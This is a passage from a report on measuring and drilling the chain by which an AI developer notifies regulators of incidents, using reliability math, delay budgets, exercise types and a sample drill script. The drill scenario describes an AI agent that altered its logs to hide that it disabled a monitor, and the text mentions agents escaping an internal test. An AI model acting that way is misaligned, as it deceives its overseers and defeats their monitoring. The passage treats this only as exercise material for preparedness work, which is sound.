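Each version of the second phone fails 10% of the time by itself, but the one on the first phone's network removes less than a third of the remaining risk, while the one with a separate provider and power supply removes nine tenths.

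Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a paper on safety equipment, defines it as the chance that all the other working channels fail once one has, and the "one in five" here has the same meaning. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three identical devices, of which two must work. Each device fails about once in 114 years, and engineers test them yearly. Although only one failure in ten is shared, shared causes account for about 87% of the system's chance of failing when needed.

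The illustrative fraction of 0.2 is pessimistic by the standards of the nuclear industry. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) sets out a method for scoring the fraction for control equipment in nuclear plants. An analyst grades eight factors from A to E. The worst grade on all eight gives a fraction of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. A fraction of 0.2 may be fair for a portal and a phone that rely on the same company network, and too high if the manager can call from a personal mobile.

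The calculation so far assumes that the manager notices when the portal has failed. In the nuclear method, the NRC lets analysts assume that a crew will correct an error only if there is a way to correct it, a cue that reveals it, someone responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time left after the cue appears. A portal that accepts a form and then loses it gives no cue unless the company expects an acknowledgement and someone checks for it. If the manager notices only half of the portal's failures, the chance of losing the report at this hand-off rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

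### Hidden failures and how often to test

Most of the phone's 10% chance of failure comes from hidden failure. Suppose the department's contact details stop working at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. If the company tests the number once a year, the chance that it is not working on a random day is about 9%. With monthly tests, the chance is under 1%.

The calculation starts from a test that has just succeeded. If the failure rate r is constant, the chance that the number has died within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). For small values of rt this is almost exactly rt, so the chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after a test to rT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. An incident can happen at any point in that interval, so the chance that matters is the average height of the line, which is half its final height:

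chance of finding the number dead ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

| Test interval | Approximation | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Three months | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One year | 10% | 9.4% |
| Five years | 50% | 37% |

Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this average is also the fraction of time the equipment is not working. With yearly tests, the company's number is dead for about 34 days a year on average. By their method, a number found dead in a yearly test has been dead for about six months on average.

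The approximation overstates the risk when the failure rate times the interval is large, as in the five-year row, because it keeps adding risk after the number has probably already stopped working. In that case, the company should use the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT).

The approximation also leaves out the time needed to fix a fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the formula but assumes that repair is quick compared with the test interval. If the department takes two weeks to supply a new number, that adds 0.2 × 2/52, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the risk. This hardly matters with yearly tests, but it nearly doubles the risk with monthly ones. HSE also restricts the formula to equipment needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. The formula therefore usually suits an emergency number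 but not a portal that staff use every week, where each filing shows whether the portal works.

Some tests detect only some of the possible faults, and *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls these partial tests. A monthly call might show that somebody answers, but not that the person knows which official to contact. Suppose the monthly call catches 70% of possible faults and a fuller yearly drill catches the rest. The average chance of an undetected fault is then 3.6%, more than four times the figure for a monthly test that catches every fault.

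Testing can also do harm. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a test can cause a failure, introduce a defect that leads to a later failure, or check the wrong component. A company tests the wrong component if it calls the number in its reporting software but not the one on its printed contact sheet, which is probably what went wrong at Optus.

A scheduled test helps only if someone runs it. Countries that belong to the International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks, must confirm the contact details of their national reporting offices every year. In 2022, 74% of those offices confirmed or updated them (WHO, 2023). A skipped confirmation lengthens the time between checks, though the number may still work. If a company randomly skipped 26% of its yearly tests, its chance of finding the number dead when it needed to report would rise from 9% to about 15%.

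The failure rate is probably not constant either, because offices change their addresses when they reorganise or move. This is another reason to test after every announced change.

If the company has two phone numbers, it should test them at different times. If it tests both on the same day each year, both are most likely to be dead late in the year. The chance that both are dead when an incident happens is then 1.15%, rather than the 0.9% given by multiplying 9.4% by itself. Testing one in January and the other in July reduces the chance from 1.15% to 0.74% with the same number of tests.

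### Adding up the delays

A message can arrive too late even if it isn't lost. An email sent at 18:00 on Friday to an inbox that staff next read at 09:00 on Monday waits 63 hours. That wait alone breaks a 24-hour deadline, and it leaves nine hours of a 72-hour deadline for every other step in the chain.

The average wait does not show such cases. If staff read the inbox at 09:00 every working day and messages arrive at random hours, the average wait is about 22 hours. But every message that arrives between 09:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Sunday, two days in seven, waits longer than 24 hours and would miss a 24-hour deadline.

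Public health provides some measured reply times. In December 2024 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) tested its contacts in 35 member states. According to PAHO (2025), 24 replied to its email within an hour, 32 within 24 hours and 34 within 36 hours. A planner who allowed an hour, based on the typical reply time, would be wrong for about a third of the countries. Three of the 35, or 9%, missed a 24-hour limit. PAHO reached every state by email or telephone, and 32 by both.

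Nuclear engineers have found the same pattern in people. The NRC notes that most crews finish a task in about the same time while a few take much longer, so it recommends modelling the times with a curve that has a long tail of slow cases. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required, even a maximum, can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions.

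To set a time limit for each hand-off, a company can ask the people who do it within how many minutes they would finish half of their attempts, and within how many they would finish 95%. The NRC uses a similar pair of estimates, 30 and 40 minutes, in its example of installing a portable generator. The limit should be close to the 95% figure, and when it passes, the company should take the default action that the map already needs for a late approval.

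The limits, the longest wait at the receiving end, and the time needed to repeat a failed step must then all fit inside the deadline. If staff read an inbox only on working mornings, a message can wait there for 72 hours, so no internal limits can guarantee that the report meets a 72-hour deadline. That wait would also exceed the 24 hours that the company's map allowed for its last hand-off. The budgets below assume that the company has found an official who answers at all hours.

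| Step | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to safety lead | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Safety lead to lawyer | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Lawyer to compliance manager | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Manager to official | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Finding a lost message and repeating the step | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Spare | 9 hours | 20 hours |

### One chain under three deadlines

To combine the pieces into a single estimate, suppose the company has not yet set any limits and an engineer discovers an incident at a random hour of the week.

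| Hand-off | Chance that it works | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to safety lead | 98% | 1 hour |
| Safety lead to lawyer | 98% | 3 hours |
| Lawyer to compliance manager | 98% | 8 hours, or 72 hours one time in five |
| Manager to official, by portal with phone fallback | 98.6% | Until 09:00 on the next working day |

The lawyer takes 72 hours when she waits for outside counsel. Her average is about 21 hours, though she never takes that amount of time. About one report in four would miss the 72-hour deadline even if none were lost, although the average delays add up to only 1 + 3 + 21 + 22 = 47 hours.

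Multiplying the four chances in the table gives a 92.8% chance that the report gets through at all. The chance that it arrives on time also depends on the deadline.

To meet a 24-hour deadline, the lawyer must be quick, which happens 80% of the time. The manager then sends the report 12 hours after discovery, which leaves 12 hours for an official to read it. An official will read it in time only if it arrives in the 12 hours before one of the five weekly readings. Those periods cover 60 of the week's 168 hours, or 36%. The overall chance of meeting the deadline is 0.928 × 0.8 × 0.36 = 27%.

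With a 72-hour deadline, the lawyer must again be quick, but an official then has 60 hours to read the report. Only a report that arrives between 09:00 and 21:00 on Friday will wait longer than that. Incidents discovered between 21:00 on Thursday and 09:00 on Friday are therefore the ones at risk. An incident discovered at 18:00 on Friday reaches the official after 63 hours, nine hours before the deadline. The overall chance of meeting the deadline is 0.928 × 0.8 × 0.93 = 69%.

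For 15 days, even the slowest combination of delays fits, so the chance is 92.8%.

The company can then change one thing at a time and recalculate.

| Repair | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 69% | 93% |
| An official who answers within an hour, day or night | **74%** | 74% | 93% |
| Manager files after 8 hours if the lawyer has not ruled | 33% | **86%** | 93% |
| A daily check that finds lost messages and resends them once | 27% | 73% | **99.9%** |
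| A second phone that the shared cause cannot reach | 27% | 70% | 94% |
| Monthly tests of the phone number instead of yearly | 27% | 69% | 93% |

Under a 24-hour deadline, the company gains most from a receiver who answers at night and at weekends. It can look for one because the state laws let it choose whom to warn of imminent danger. Such a receiver and the lawyer's time limit together bring the chance that the report arrives in time to 93%. A daily check adds nothing because it finds a lost message too late, so the company needs to follow up on a missing acknowledgement within an hour or two.

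The chance of meeting the 72-hour deadline depends most on how quickly the lawyer works. If the manager can file before the legal question is settled, the lawyer's speed no longer matters. Under the 15-day deadline, speed hardly matters, and the main risk is that somebody stops working on the report and nobody notices. Regularly checking the list of open incidents would usually catch this.

A second phone and more frequent tests add little because the portal already handles 95% of reports. They matter much more when the telephone is the direct line, as it probably would be for an urgent warning to the police. If a phone number is the only channel to the official and is tested once a year, the report gets through 85% of the time. Monthly tests raise that to 93%.

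### Where the estimate can go wrong

Multiplying the chances is accurate only if the hand-offs fail independently, and a serious incident strains all of them at once. The engineers are busy with the problem, the lawyer has other urgent calls and the company may have shut down its email. Suppose nine incidents in ten are routine, with a 1% failure rate at each hand-off, and one in ten is a crisis, with an 11% rate. The average is still 2%. Across all incidents, four hand-offs work 93% of the time, slightly more often than if failures were independent, because they cluster in the same few reports. In a crisis, all four work only 63% of the time. A company that checks only its average would miss this, so it should run the calculation separately for the worst incident it can plausibly imagine.

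Time pressure also affects the calculation, both by leaving fewer hours for each step and by making people more likely to err. The NRC counts the extra errors in Pc, not Pt, so analysts who only shorten the available time would miss them.

Repeated checks may also fail together. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on nuclear operators, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace such linked failures to a shared misunderstanding. A slip does not make a later error more likely, but an operator who has misjudged the situation will probably get later actions wrong as well. A different crew or a long gap does not guarantee that the misjudgment will be corrected, though new information that changes people's understanding can correct it. Whaley and Kelly think separate tasks are usually independent unless there is a specific reason to link them, which supports multiplying the failure probabilities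 as a starting point.

The daily check is the repair most exposed to this problem. If the safety lead wrongly marks an incident as "not reportable", the person doing the check may read the same entry and agree. If half of all lost reports go missing for a reason that persists like this, the check raises the 15-day figure from 93% to 96%, not 99.9%. It is still the best repair in the table, but the checker should look at the original alerts as well as the log.

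Human error rates are uncertain as well. The NRC's figures come from data on tasks that workers checked themselves or had colleagues check. They may not apply to a lawyer reading a new statute on a Saturday, and nobody has published comparable data for AI incident reports. The chance of meeting the 15-day deadline is 97% if each of the three internal hand-offs fails 0.5% of the time, and 85% if each fails 5% of the time. The chance of meeting the 24-hour deadline varies only between 24% and 28%, because the unread inbox accounts for most of the missed deadlines.

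The choice of repair can also depend on a guess about how often the lawyer is slow. Under the 72-hour deadline, the time limit for the lawyer is the best repair only if she is slow more than about one time in 14. Below that rate, an official who answers at all hours helps more. A company that doesn't know whether its lawyers are slow that often should check how long they took over past decisions before spending money on either repair.

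The time available is also uncertain. The NRC warns that using a single value for it understates the chance of running out of time. A developer faces this problem whenever someone could dispute when the clock started. If a regulator counted from a researcher's email that had reached the company 12 hours before the engineer noticed anything, the chance of meeting the 72-hour deadline would fall from 69% to 64%.

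The company should therefore first collect data on the inputs that most affect its own result: the receiver's reading times for a 24-hour deadline, the lawyer's delays for a 72-hour one and the number of dropped messages for a 15-day one. Jefferson and colleagues list walk-throughs, interviews with experienced operators and recorded times from training exercises as the usual sources in nuclear power. A developer can interview its staff straight away, but it will have no recorded times until it runs exercises.

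## Designing the drills

A developer can measure how well its reporting chain works by practising. A *drill* is a practice run of one task, such as sending a notification, against a stated standard. An *exercise* is a larger rehearsal around a scenario, ranging from a discussion at a table to a full-scale simulation. People who only discuss how they would notify a regulator don't find out whether anyone there answers the telephone.

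### Five kinds of test

The costs below are rough estimates for a large developer, and the frequencies are suggestions.

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact check | Call or write to each contact and ask whom they would tell | Dead numbers, old mailboxes, staff who have left | Whether the company's own people would get as far as calling | Minutes per contact | Monthly, and after any announced change |
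| Timed notification drill | Pass a practice notice from the discovering team to the official | Slow hand-offs, missing approvers, a fallback that fails | Whether staff would recognise a real incident | A few staff hours | Quarterly, at least once a year at night or a weekend |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario around a table | Disagreement over who decides and whether the law applies | Whether any channel works and how long a step takes | An hour to half a day for about ten people | Yearly, and after a change in the law |
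| Functional exercise | Do their real jobs at their real desks in response to an invented incident | How reporting competes with investigation, legal advice and press calls | Whether the company can contain the system | A day for 20 to 40 people, after weeks of preparation | Yearly |
| Full-scale exercise | Do the same, and also take real actions with outside bodies, such as cutting off a network | Shared causes, and conflicts between containing an incident and reporting it | Problems that neither the scenario nor the real actions bring out | Months of planning | Every two or three years |

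A company should start with the simplest tests, so that it finds a dead phone number before it assembles 40 people for a drill. A contact check is much more useful if the caller asks whoever answers for their name and what they would do with a report. At Three Mile Island, a simple call would have shown only that an answering service picked up the phone. Asking what the service would do with a report would have shown that it might not find a duty officer for half an hour.

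The notification drill is the only one of the cheaper tests that measures how long each hand-off takes, but it can take many drills to detect an occasional delay. If the lawyer is slow one time in five, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four drills in a year will all miss it, so the company also needs the records of her past decisions.

A tabletop exercise is better for testing judgement. Ten people with the same facts may disagree about whether a model "deceived" its developer, and it is better to find that out in a meeting than during an incident. A functional exercise adds competing demands. An engineer who can write a notice in ten minutes during a drill may take three hours if she is also trying to stop an AI agent.

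Only a full-scale exercise shows whether the reporting chain still works during the company's own response, such as shutting down the login service. But a real shutdown can interrupt customers' work, and a company that has not yet tried the smaller tests could learn most of the same things from them.

### What AI exercises have tested

Published AI exercises have mostly been discussions. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours to work through how their organisations would share information and act together in a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants included OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

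CISA held a second exercise with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. According to *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercise tested a draft playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents. The objectives for the series were to explore ways to share information, examine companies' response procedures and find improvements to industry and government plans. They did not include measuring how long a company takes to reach an agency.

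These meetings can also build trust. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists trust between the public and private sectors among the lessons of the exercise the company attended. Officials are probably less likely to mistake a strange message for a hoax if they have met the sender.

Other exercises have had participants act as a government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that the research organisation RAND ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download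 and that had few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on what the developer chose to share, because they could not assess the model themselves. They wanted developers to send information to government in a structured way, and suggested using public funding and procurement to achieve this.

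RAND has also run exercises in the United States. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic after an accidental release. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times before a simulated committee of the National Security Council. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a role-play about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. Participants had ambiguous intelligence and had to coordinate across government departments.

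In exercises like these, the organisers tell the players about the incident. In a real incident, someone at the lab would first have to notice the problem and tell the government. That took three months in the Medicare case, and a simulated cabinet that starts with a briefing skips this stage.

Researchers have tested the decision to report separately from the act of reporting. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Under the criteria, five incidents called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

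The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. A single faked sexual image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while millions of them together reach four or five. The EU's rules for banks require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU AI Act or SB 53.

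They also found legal thresholds that a developer would struggle to apply during an incident. Before an engineer can tell whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", somebody has to list those obligations and decide what a breach of each would look like in the company's data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest using walkthroughs to find such thresholds and replacing them with measurable proxies before an incident occurs. A company can copy this method with little effort by taking ten past events, giving staff only what was known on the first day, and timing how long they take to decide whether to report. The study did not time a company's on-call staff making this decision.

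Developers also rehearse privately. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through different scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which draws on Axios reporting. AI companies were considering scenarios that included a swarm of agents escaping an internal test, but the planning Axios described was about the public and political reaction. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to regular safety drills. Neither company's statement includes a time limit for reaching a regulator.

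None of these accounts describes anyone sending a notice through a live channel against a legal deadline. This is unsurprising for 2024, when none of the AI reporting rules had taken effect. A company may have run such a drill since then without publishing it, but on the public record, the AI industry has practised deciding what to do about an incident much more than reporting it to the authorities.

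### What the guidance and the laws ask for

The most direct official advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued in October 2026. The document is voluntary and meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls.

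Practice 2.2 is to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. It includes no frequency or standard for passing. Two neighbouring practices would make drills more useful. One is to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, so that a drill can test how staff apply them. The other is to create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to the developer. A company can test that channel by having a friendly researcher send a practice warning on a Sunday. This channel matters as much as the internal alarm, since outsiders found the OpenAI agents on the German wiki.

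The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want developers to meet their legal reporting duties and also to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with units at NIST and the NSA. A developer that plans to do this needs two more rows in its map and two more contacts in its monthly check.

NIST is working on fuller guidance. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency's possible next steps include tabletop exercises. A research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), calls for operational exercises as well as tabletop ones, on scenarios such as model theft or a compromised training process.

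Experts and governments have done less testing than these documents recommend. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It concludes that many organisations have response plans but often have not tested them, and may never have tried their communication channels under realistic conditions. Staff may have forgotten their training, or models may have advanced so much that the procedures no longer fit. The experts suggest measures including regular industry drills, exercises convened by regulators and a legal duty to demonstrate response capacity before releasing a high-risk system. These findings are the informed opinion of people who work in the field, and the summary does not count how many plans are untested.

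The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that cross-border exercises were among the most evident gaps.

None of the AI laws described earlier requires a developer to drill its reporting chain, but in California a company could create that duty for itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. So a company that promises quarterly notification drills in its framework would have to hold them. The public could check whether it keeps that promise, but the legal duty to keep it may also lead cautious lawyers to leave drills out of the framework.

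### Industries that test the line itself

Nuclear power, oil shipping and public health have rules or programmes for testing whether a message gets through. The tests differ in who starts them and how far the message travels.

| Scheme | Who starts the test | Where the message ends | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear communications tests | The plant | The regulator's operations centre | Monthly |
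| US oil-spill notification drills (PREP) | The ship or facility operator | The operator's own response manager | Quarterly |
| International nuclear exercises (ConvEx, first level) | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Each country's contact point | Every year |
| Exercise Crystal | A regional office of the World Health Organization | Each country's contact office, which then replies to WHO | Every year |

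The nuclear rules are the strictest. Appendix E to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations requires each plant to test its communications with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters and regional operations centre every month. It must test from the control room, the technical support centre where engineers gather in an emergency, and the facility that manages the wider response. Testing from all three catches a faulty telephone in one room that a test from another would miss. The plant's plan must also name the people in charge at both ends of each link, their alternates, and the main and backup means of communication.

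A monthly test mainly shows that the line works. Every two years, each site must also hold an exercise that tests the timing and content of its emergency procedures. The plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Federal planning guidance from 1980 also recommended that communication drills check whether the receiver understands the message.

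The oil industry's drills follow the National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program, or PREP, whose guidelines come from the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and two other federal agencies. Every operator with a spill plan must have a "qualified individual", someone who can be reached at any hour and has authority to hire contractors and spend money on a response. Four times a year, the operator runs a drill in which it contacts that person in the way its plan specifies and records the confirmation. At least one of the four drills should be outside business hours.

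This drill is cheap enough for almost any company to copy. It also reaches somebody with the authority to act, whereas an ordinary test call might reach only a receptionist. But it stops inside the operator's organisation, so an operator could pass every quarter with an outdated number for the government. An AI developer that copied it exactly would test the hand-offs between its engineer and its compliance manager, but not the final one to the regulator.

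The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises under two treaties adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which cover notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and helping them respond. These "Convention Exercises", or ConvEx, have three levels. The first tests whether each country's contact point is available and answers. The second practises particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms or asking for assistance. The third is a full-scale exercise held every few years. More than 75 countries and ten international organisations took part in the June 2025 exercise, which simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant and ran for 36 hours.

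AI regulators could copy this arrangement of frequent small tests and rare large ones. A country that fails the first level learns that its contact point is faulty before the next full-scale exercise, by which time the fault might be several years old.

Exercise Crystal works in a similar way for disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization's Western Pacific office sends details of a fictional outbreak to the national offices that report to it. Their staff assess the event under the criteria in the International Health Regulations and reply through their normal channels. The regulations give countries 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing an event, so the exercise can combine the decision to report, the form and the channel, which is close to what an AI developer needs to practise.

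Measured reply times are the most useful result of such tests. The Pan American test described earlier showed how many countries replied within an hour and how many within a day. If an AI regulator published the same two figures for developers and for its own desk, they would replace several of the guesses in the last section's calculations.

### A complete drill for a developer

Here is a script that a developer could use in New York in spring 2027. It tests the three hand-offs inside the company and the final one to the state's Department of Financial Services, using the time limits from the map. The *controller* runs the drill, hands out cards with new facts, and has no other role in the reporting chain. The *players* are whoever is on call that weekend. OpenAI, for example, has response leads and on-call rotations across several functions, according to its statement in the Future of Life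 Institute (2025) collection. A company organised like this should choose players from the rota and leave out anyone who wrote the plan.

The drill's objective is for a responsible official at the department to confirm by 22:00 on Saturday 15 May that she has received the first notice, even though the company's lawyer cannot rule on it and the state's portal is down.

In this scenario, an AI agent working on internal engineering tasks has altered its activity logs to hide that it switched off a monitor. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. The scenario is deliberately unclear about whether this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

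**Start.** Friday 14 May at 18:00, which would make a real report due on Monday at 18:00.

| Latest time | Card from the controller | What the players should do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | To the engineer: the scenario | Page the safety lead |
| 19:00 | None | Safety lead answers and opens the incident log |
| 22:00 | The lawyer does not answer. To her deputy: "You want advice from outside counsel, who is away until Monday." | Safety lead reaches the deputy, whose 20 hours begin |
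| Saturday, 18:00 | None | Compliance manager prepares a short notice, with the legal question marked as open |
| 18:05 | To the manager: "The portal shows an error page." | Save the card as if it were a screenshot, wait 15 minutes |
| 18:20 | "The portal shows the same error." | Telephone the department on the fallback number |
| 22:00 | None | An official reads back the drill number and the main facts |

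If the players work faster than the map allows, the later steps happen sooner. Starting on a Friday evening still puts the call on a Saturday, when the department's desk is most likely to be empty. If the manager decides to file on Friday night without waiting for the deputy, the controller should let her and bring out the portal cards early.

The manager sends this notice by email and reads it out on the telephone:

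> THIS IS A DRILL. Practice notice D-2027-02 to the New York Department of Financial Services. No incident has happened. In this drill, our staff found at 18:00 on Friday 14 May that an internal AI agent had altered its logs to hide that it had switched off a monitor. The agent is contained. We are still deciding whether the law requires a report. Please call the number below, read back the drill number and tell us whom you would inform. THIS IS A DRILL.

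A drill can test the reporting chain without running a live agent or altering a real log. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems to attack an operator's controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, and a drill without a live agent avoids that risk.

**Stop conditions.** The controller ends the drill if any of these happens:

- a real incident begins at the company, or the department needs its desk for one
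- someone outside the drill starts to act on it as real, for example by calling the police or warning a customer
- a player is about to shut down a live system
- nobody at the department has replied by 22:00 on Saturday

In the first case, the words "stop drill, real event" end the drill at once. In every case, the controller contacts each person and desk that received a message, tells them the drill is over and records their confirmation. This matters most in the last case, because an unread practice notice in a state inbox could alarm whoever opens it on Monday.

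Each log entry records the time, sender, receiver, channel and result, and whether the controller's script caused the result. An invented log from this drill might read as follows.

| Time | Hand-off and channel | Result | Scripted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:04 | Engineer to safety lead, pager | Answered at 18:16 | No |
| 18:25 | Safety lead to lawyer, telephone | No answer | Yes |
| 18:30 | Safety lead to deputy, number on the printed sheet | Number not in service | No |
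| 19:50 | Safety lead to deputy, number from a colleague | Deputy asks for outside counsel | Yes |
| Saturday, 15:50 | Manager to department, portal | Error page | Yes |
| 16:05 | Manager to department, portal | Same error | Yes |
| 16:08 | Manager to department, telephone | Voicemail; message left | No |
| 17:20 | Duty official to manager, who rings her back | Official reads back the facts and would tell her director on Monday | No |

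The company met its objective with more than four hours to spare, but the unscripted entries show two faults. The dead number on the printed sheet caused an 80-minute delay, and the department would have held the news until Monday. The deputy's 20 hours don't belong in the company's estimate of how long lawyers take, because the controller's card caused that delay.

The drill used a card to simulate the portal outage, so it does not show whether the real portal works. The company can test that during the monthly contact check by logging in and, if the department allows it, submitting a form marked as a test. Later drills can change the difficulty by starting the clock with an outside researcher's email, having staff work with the company's network switched off, or requiring them to notify the European AI Office in the middle of the American night.

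If the department will not take part, a colleague from another team can play the official, but the log should then list the final hand-off as untested.

### Announced and unannounced drills

When staff know the hour of a drill, they keep their phones charged, cancel plans and reread the procedure. An announced drill therefore shows how fast the reporting chain can work, but it is poor evidence of what would happen on an ordinary Saturday. It is still useful, because a company that fails an announced drill will almost certainly fail an unannounced one.

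Unannounced drills measure ordinary readiness better than announced ones. The 1980 federal guidance for nuclear planners called for some exercises to be unannounced. Every six years, organisations were to start one exercise between 6 p.m. and midnight and another between midnight and 6 a.m. The PREP programme also lets federal agencies begin oil-spill exercises without warning the operator.

Surprise drills take people away from their families and other work, and the engineer who receives the card may be handling a real problem that the controller doesn't know about. Staff who feel that a drill was a trap may also become less willing to report their own mistakes, and the company needs those reports.

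Announcing the period in which a drill will happen, but not the hour, avoids most of these problems. The company can tell staff that one drill will happen between April and June, possibly at night, and that nobody will face discipline for the result. Only the controller and one senior manager know the time. The company should probably announce the first drill in full, so that people learn the procedure before they are tested on following it unprompted.

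### Bringing in the regulator's desk

A drill that leaves out the final hand-off to the regulator misses a lot, because the developer controls that step least. In the earlier calculation for a 24-hour deadline, having an official who answers at all hours helped more than any repair inside the company, and a drill without the regulator would never have revealed that.

A developer should write to the receiving office some weeks ahead, propose a two-month period for the drill and ask for a liaison who will know the exact time. The officer on duty need not know it. The developer should also ask whether the office accepts test forms, how it wants them marked and whether it will say afterwards what happened to the notice. Even if the office refuses, the developer learns something about how it receives reports.

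Regulators can also run drills. New York and Illinois will hold the names of three contacts for every large developer, so either state could phone them at 3 a.m. once a year and record who answers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its member countries. This would test whether regulators can reach developers with questions. Incident reports go the other way, often through different people and phone numbers, so developers still have to run their own drills.

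The 24-hour rule may require a developer to warn the police or fire service, but a practice call to an emergency line could delay a real caller, and a false report can be a crime. The developer should instead ask each service for a liaison officer's number, test that number, and ask the officer how the control room would handle an urgent call about an AI system.

Drills add little work for regulators, who may object that they have too few staff. If 15 developers each drilled an office four times a year, the office would receive 60 practice calls, or a little over one a week.

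### Telling a drill from an incident

With sixty practice calls a year, an official could also easily mistake a real report for a drill. If the office receives two real reports in the same year, 97% of the calls to its desk are drills.

Something like this happened on 11 September 2001. US air defence staff were preparing for a large exercise when Boston's air traffic centre called about a hijacked aircraft. The officer who answered immediately asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said clearly that it was real, so the question took only seconds. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the exercise had, if anything, speeded up the response, because more people were on duty.

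The opposite mistake had worse consequences in Hawaii. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. According to the federal investigation, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real. The incoming supervisor was not overseeing the drill because he thought it was for the other shift. The agency had no correction ready, and people waited 38 minutes for one.

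The Hawaii drill message was marked as a drill, but the marking failed because the text contradicted it. A practice notice should therefore leave out any wording from a real alert that would be false in a drill. The model notice above states twice that it is a drill, and also that no incident has happened, so someone who reads only the middle can still tell that it is not a real report. On the telephone, the caller should ask the official to repeat that it is a drill before going on. The controller should write the cancellation message before the drill starts and keep the numbers of everyone who might receive the notice.

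Marking a message as a drill may keep it from testing the path a real report would take, because a mail filter or an assistant sorting the inbox may put anything with "drill" in the subject line into a separate folder. The developer can ask the liaison whether the office has such a rule. If it does, a telephone call is the better test, since a person has to answer before hearing the word "drill".

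Real notices should open with "This is a real incident" and have a reference number in a different format from the drill numbers, so that a tired official does not confuse the two. If a message has no marking, or anyone doubts what it is, the receiver should treat it as real and call the sender back on a phone number already on file.

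## Witnessing a drill and judging the result

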